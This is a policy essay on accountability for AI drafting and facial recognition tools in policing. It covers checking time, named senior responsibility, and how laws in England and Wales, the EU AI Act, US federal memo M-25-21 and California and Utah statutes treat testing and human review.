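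Time to check the output is the hardest condition to meet, because forces buy the tool to save time. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to write a statement from a 40-minute interview. The tool produces a draft in three minutes. Listening to the whole recording takes another 40 and corrections take ten, for a total of 53 minutes, so the force saves seven. If the officer skims the draft for ten minutes instead of listening, the saving rises to 37 minutes, 30 of which come from the lighter check. A force that announces savings on that scale has in effect decided that its staff will skim. Some checking can be selective, for instance by replaying only the passages that support the most important facts, but a closed-case test has to show that this catches enough errors.

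Thorne similarly distinguishes someone who reads a draft and finds it reasonable from someone who compares it with the evidence. Only the person who has made that comparison can say why anyone should trust the draft. The officer therefore needs access to the recording, messages or video, on the same screen as the draft if possible.

Liberty's demand that officers understand a tool's limitations depends on testing, because training can't cover limitations that haven't been measured. A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives officers nothing specific to look for, but if they are told, for example, that this version tends to turn "I think" into "I saw", they know which sentences to replay.

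Finally, the force should keep logging versions, requests, drafts and corrections after the pilot ends, because an officer's memory is not enough, especially when testifying a year later. The record exposes a dishonest officer and protects an honest one, who can show that the software wrote a false sentence and that they corrected three others. Thomas Drohan, who wrote the TechRadar article, warns that an unapproved chatbot can leave the organisation with no record of what staff asked it or what it returned. His company sells software for investigators and stands to gain from the warning, but he is right.

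### One false detail, two people who answer for it

The officer who signs cannot meet any of these conditions alone, because someone more senior chose the tool, set the time allowed for each draft and decided what to store. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) addresses chief officers, managers and users separately, and covers buying and retiring a tool as well as using it. The case officer should answer for the evidence in their own case, and a named senior official should answer for the decision to let officers use the tool at all.

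In an invented example, two men fight outside a pub, and a witness tells a constable in a recorded video call, "He had something in his hand, I couldn't see what." The AI's draft statement reads, "He was holding a knife." The constable approves it, the tired witness signs it, and a prosecutor brings a more serious charge. The suspect spends three weeks in custody before his solicitor plays the recording.

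| What people will ask | The constable answers | The assistant chief constable answers |
|---|---|---|
| What did the witness say? | By comparing the statement with the recording | By showing that the force keeps recordings and drafts |
| Why did the mistake get through? | By saying which passages they replayed | By producing the test results and the time allowed for checks |
| Has it happened in other cases? | They cannot know | By listing every statement drafted with that version |
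| What happens now? | They correct the statement and tell the prosecutor | They order a recheck and decide whether to suspend the tool |

Whether a constable is to blame for approving a false sentence can depend on what the force did beforehand. Suppose the force had tested the tool on 300 closed cases and found that it turned an uncertain description into a definite one in three of them. The force then warned officers to replay any mention of a weapon and allowed half an hour for each draft. A constable who approved the mention of a knife without listening to the recording would have a lot to explain. Now suppose the force had tested nothing, allowed ten minutes and kept the recordings in a system that constables couldn't open. The constable's name is still on the statement, but it mostly identifies the person closest to the failure.

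Only the senior official can see the pattern. Suppose the force drafts 20,000 statements a year, spread evenly over 100 officers. At an error rate of 1%, 200 drafts contain a false detail of this kind. If officers catch 80% of these, 40 get through. But each officer sees only about two a year and misses one roughly every two and a half years, so none of them would think the tool had a problem. The force could discipline the officer responsible for each missed error and still have 40 more false statements the following year.

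Senior people can easily avoid being the accountable person. According to Cardoso, every chief constable in England and Wales signed up to a covenant in 2023 promising transparent, accountable and responsible use of AI, and Liberty is still waiting for them to keep it. Bisknell (2026) reports in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI* that in September 2026 Derbyshire's policing boss called AI a "global threat" but said the cash-strapped force had no choice but to use it to meet demand. The financial pressure is no doubt real, but people can't be held accountable for something they had no choice about, and forces still choose which tools to adopt, for which tasks and after what tests.

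A chief constable can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If ministers set the date for a national rollout and a central body selects the software, the chief who formally adopts it may have little more control than the constable who signs the draft. In that case, the named senior person should be whoever could have stopped the rollout, even if that is an official in the Home Office or at PoliceAI.

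Naming an accountable person therefore does some good even without a test. The suspect in the pub case knows whom to challenge, the court has someone to question, and if an officer has deliberately slanted a file, investigators know where to begin. But it protects only weakly against the tool's mistakes until a test has shown what those mistakes are and how many of them a careful officer catches in the time allowed. The assistant chief constable should have to publish those two results, under their own name, before asking any constable to sign.

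## What does the law already require?

The assistant chief constable in the pub example would probably break no law by launching the drafting tool without publishing either result. In the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States, the main laws on police AI are more likely to require a human somewhere in the process than a test of the tool. When they require a test, they usually let the supplier or the agency run it.

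Legislators have gone furthest on biometrics. The table compares the rules for a tool that searches a photo database for a suspect's face.

| | Test before use? | Outside tester? | Human review? | Reviewer on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes, for bias | No | Under police policy, not statute | Partly, in access logs |
| European Union, from December 2027 | Yes, by the supplier | Only if the supplier has not fully applied official standards | Yes, by two people, unless the law makes an exception | Yes, in the tool's logs |
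| US federal agencies | Yes | No, but an uninvolved colleague reviews the paperwork | Yes, in a form "suitable" for the use | No, but the official who accepts the risk must sign |

American state and local police are missing from the table because the federal rules do not bind them and state laws differ.

### The British duty to look for bias

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police for using live facial recognition near him in Cardiff, in a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was defective. The force had also failed in its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how the technology might affect people of different races and sexes.

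The equality ruling is the closest thing in British law to a duty to test. The court found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, either directly or through independent verification, that the software was not biased, though it did not find that the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges said this did not excuse the force from making its own enquiries. The force had looked at the sex and ethnicity of the people its cameras flagged, but it had automatically deleted the data on everyone else, so nobody could calculate an error rate for each group.

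South Wales Police also pointed out that an officer had to agree with a match before anyone stopped the person. The judges did not accept that this was enough, partly because people make mistakes too, especially when identifying faces.

The Bridges duty has limits. A force may do the checking itself, and if it finds bias, it must take that seriously but does not automatically have to stop using the tool. Other parts of the Equality Act do forbid discrimination. The duty covers only differences between protected groups, so a drafting tool that invented a fact in one in 20 statements, at the same rate for every group, would pass this check.

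### When adding a human removes a safeguard

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, including those for the police, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" that have a serious adverse effect on someone. A police force must tell the person about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The force can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as race or biometrics, the force needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis for automating it.

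If a reviewer is meaningfully involved, the decision falls outside these rules and the affected person loses these safeguards. The Act does not set how many errors a reviewer must catch for the involvement to count as meaningful, though ministers can define the term further. If a force's own test showed that its reviewers missed four in five errors, a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that their involvement was not meaningful.

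Few of the tools covered so far would trigger these rules. A face search produces a lead, a risk score usually goes to an officer, and a drafted statement is not a decision. Older laws matter more for statements. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a written statement can replace live testimony only if the witness has signed it and declared it true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires forces to verify the quality of personal data before they share it, but it does not specify how or say that a person must do it.

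The official code on disclosure also requires investigators to keep draft witness statements that differ from the final version. This rule was written with human drafts in mind, but it helps explain why Hertfordshire's officers had to disclose so many versions.

### Policy, a consultation and an inquiry

Government policy goes further than the law. The factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* calls for "a robust assessment of algorithms before use" and says it should be clear who is accountable for a tool's performance and for how staff use its output. These two principles are close to the campaigners' demands, but the factsheet does not say who should carry out the assessment or what result a tool must achieve. A suspect also could not go to court solely because a force had ignored the factsheet.

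The government may introduce a law specific to facial recognition. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on a legal framework for biometrics and similar technologies, including a possible new regulator. Six months later, the factsheet described the framework as yet to be developed. The consultation creates no legal duties, so until Parliament passes a new law, forces must follow the Bridges judgment and general laws on equality, human rights and data protection.

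The Home Affairs Committee inquiry could influence that law, though the committee can only recommend changes. Its published questions cover barriers to using technology, cost savings, national procurement, data security, and the governance needed to keep police use proportionate and maintain public confidence. None mentions accuracy or who should test a tool, but the governance question is broad enough for witnesses to raise both. The committee has good reason to be sceptical of promised benefits, since it notes that police abandoned an attempt to modernise the Police National Database after it failed to meet standards for time, cost and quality.

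### Europe's rules, and their delay

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. In policing, these include remote face recognition, many risk scores and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most police uses because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission had proposed linking the start date to when the standards were ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the member states insisted on a fixed date instead.

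A high-risk system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A police force that buys a risk-scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the main duties apply.

Since February 2025, the law has banned police from predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. It has also banned them from using live facial recognition in public places, except for narrow purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, they normally need a judge or an independent authority to approve the search first.

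### Who marks the supplier's work

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds set in advance. This resembles the College of Policing's advice to set the pass mark first. But the provider chooses the thresholds and can decide whether to include tests in real-world conditions.

For high-risk systems other than biometric ones, the provider also decides whether its product meets the requirements. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, prescribes "internal control", a procedure with no outside assessor. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, examine its own technical documents, and confirm that it developed the product as those documents describe. An outsider could catch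 a false claim later, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that a team can also be honestly wrong about how its model will perform.

A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

Biometric systems face stricter checks, at least for now. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied official standards, and those standards are delayed. Until they are published, an outside body has to assess the system. For police tools, that body is the public authority that supervises the market. The assessing body can run its own tests if it finds the provider's inadequate.

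A substantial modification requires a new assessment. That may not cover every routine update to a language model.

### Two people, or two entries in a log

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not require evidence that they catch errors, and the experiments on human checkers suggest that awareness alone will not be enough.

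The EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote face recognition identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule if they consider the check disproportionate. A recital in the Act, which explains how to read the rule, also weakens it by saying that one of the two can be the person operating the system, and that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. The Act requires the logs to identify both people, which is more than most laws do, but an entry shows only that someone clicked "confirm".

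From December 2027, *Article 26* will also require deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These are close to the conditions an accountable human needs, but the article does not mention enough time to do the job. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period, but a serious criminal case can easily take longer than that to reach trial.

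The same article covers face searches after a crime. Police will need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, except when they use the search to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. That exception probably covers the most common search, in which officers have a picture but no name. Police must still record each use in the case file, and they may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the match. That last rule would have required police to have more than the match before arresting Angela Lipps.

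Under *Article 27*, public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it. They have to describe who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, but they can do all this without running the system on any cases.

### Europe permits real-case tests but does not require them

Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, a provider may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions if it follows a written plan. The market authority must approve the plan, but in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.

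People in the test must normally give informed consent. Police tests can go ahead without it if asking would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. A shadow test could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a live pilot could not guarantee that nobody would be harmed.

The July 2026 delay did not cover this part of the Act. A supplier that wants to run a careful trial must therefore follow rules now, while one that sells the same tool without a trial can wait until December 2027.

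### Washington's rules for its own agencies

Each new US administration can rewrite the rules on federal use of AI. The Biden administration issued rules in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 with *Memo 25-21* (2025), or M-25-21. It binds executive agencies such as the FBI, but not local police, who do most American police work. It also excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from its main safeguards.

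M-25-21 comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The memo presumes that many police uses qualify, including face recognition, crime forecasts and risk assessments of individuals. Having a human reviewer does not exempt a tool from these rules, although it can under British law on automated decisions.

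Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met the minimum requirements for high-impact AI, and they must stop using any tool that doesn't meet them. They must test each tool before use in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. An agency that cannot see the code can query the tool and study its answers, or send test data to the vendor and get results back. In the second case, the vendor runs its own product on the test and reports the score, so the agency could learn something useful only if it withheld the correct answers and checked the outputs itself.

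The agency must also write an impact assessment, and someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it. OMB calls this an independent review. The reviewer does not have to run the tool and may work for the same chief who wants to buy it. Another official then signs to accept the risk, which at least identifies who decided to go ahead.

An agency can pilot an AI tool on real cases without meeting the minimum requirements if the pilot is limited in scale and length and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still follow the requirements where practicable. The memorandum does not define "limited", so a large pilot could put many people at risk before the main test. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out "when possible", but someone under arrest is unlikely to get that choice.

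The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons, which is a useful safeguard when a waiver lets it skip a test.

M-25-21 gives some better advice on testing but does not require agencies to follow it. It encourages agencies buying AI to test the system in real-world conditions and make sure the vendor has not trained it on the test data.

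### Signatures in the states

California was early to regulate AI-written police reports. Senator Jesse Arreguín proposed the law, SB 524, because a report can influence whether someone loses their liberty and because, he said, "AI hallucinations happen at significant rates" (*Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*). The law has been in force since January 2026 as *Penal Code section 13663*, but it does not require anyone to measure how often hallucinations happen.

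Police agencies in California must instead have a policy with the following rules for reports that AI has written, fully or partly:

- The report names every AI program used and states prominently that AI helped to write it.
- The officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from. Draft One does not keep its drafts, so it would not meet this rule. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which gives officers some protection if they correct a mistake. Vendors may not sell the data, but they may use it to improve accuracy.

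The law has gaps. It covers software that writes reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot, even though unapproved chatbots caused some of the worst trouble in England. If an officer asks for a second draft with new instructions, the law only requires the agency to keep the first.

Before the law passed, a legislative committee noted in *SB 524* (2025) that officers already had to review and finish the drafts. The signature made that expectation a formal statement but added no way to find out whether the officer had watched the footage.

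A similar law passed in Utah in 2025 requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked the report for accuracy. Other places have no such law. Officers in several New Jersey towns already use AI to draft incident reports, while others are waiting for regulations and proof that it works (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, 2026). A prosecutor can act sooner than a legislature, as in 2024, when the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI.

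Washington State requires a more realistic test. Under its 2020 law on facial recognition, public agencies must test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. The vendor must also make it technically possible for outsiders to test the software for accuracy and bias. This removes one of the main obstacles to independent testing, but the law does not require any outsider to do it.

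### One report writer under four sets of rules

Suppose a force or agency wants to introduce an AI tool that drafts officers' reports from body-worn video.

| | Must anyone test it first? | Must an outsider test it? | Must a person review each report? | Can others identify that person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Only for bias and, if the risk is high, data protection | No | Not expressly, but an officer who signs a statement declares it true | Yes, if the report becomes a signed statement |
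| European Union | Probably not under the AI Act | No | National law decides | National law decides |
| US federal agency | Only if the tool counts as high-impact | No | Only if it counts as high-impact, and not necessarily every report | Not necessarily |
| California police | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In England and Wales, the reasoning in Bridges should extend to the speech recognition inside the tool. If it makes more mistakes with some accents, errors may fall more heavily on people of some ethnic backgrounds, so the force would need to check for that. The same reasoning would not require the force to count hallucinations that affect everyone equally. If the tool drafts a victim's statement instead of an officer's, the victim signs it, so the signature does not identify the officer who was supposed to check the draft.

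The tool is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include report writing. It might become high-risk if it also assessed a witness's reliability. Since August 2026, the Act has required generative AI to add a machine-readable mark to its output, with exceptions for basic editing and some police uses. Older systems had until 2 December to comply. A defence lawyer could not tell from a hidden mark whether anyone had checked the report.

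OMB does not list report writing among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. A federal agency could argue that the officer's own account, not the AI's draft, is the basis for a charge. Because report writing is unlisted, the agency would not have to file the written explanation that OMB requires when an agency takes a listed use off the high-impact list. The tool could count as high-impact if it also translated a Spanish-speaking witness's words, because translation is on the list when it directly informs an official decision.

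Suppose the draft says that a man threw the first punch, but the video shows that he was defending himself. The officer reads the draft in two minutes without replaying the video, believes it and signs. In England, the officer would commit an offence under the 1967 Act only by wilfully stating something they knew was false or did not believe. California's offence of filing a false police report also requires the officer to know that the statement is false. Either officer might be disciplined for carelessness, but trusting the tool is a defence to the criminal charge, and that defence is easier to believe the more the officer trusts the tool.

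California's record-keeping requirement may prove more useful than its signature requirement. Police there must now keep the first AI draft with the signed report and record which footage the tool used. A researcher could compare a random sample of drafts and their signed reports with the footage to estimate how often the tool makes serious errors and what share of them officers correct. The law does not require agencies to keep the footage, open their files to researchers or run such a test, but any police chief in the state could already start collecting this data.
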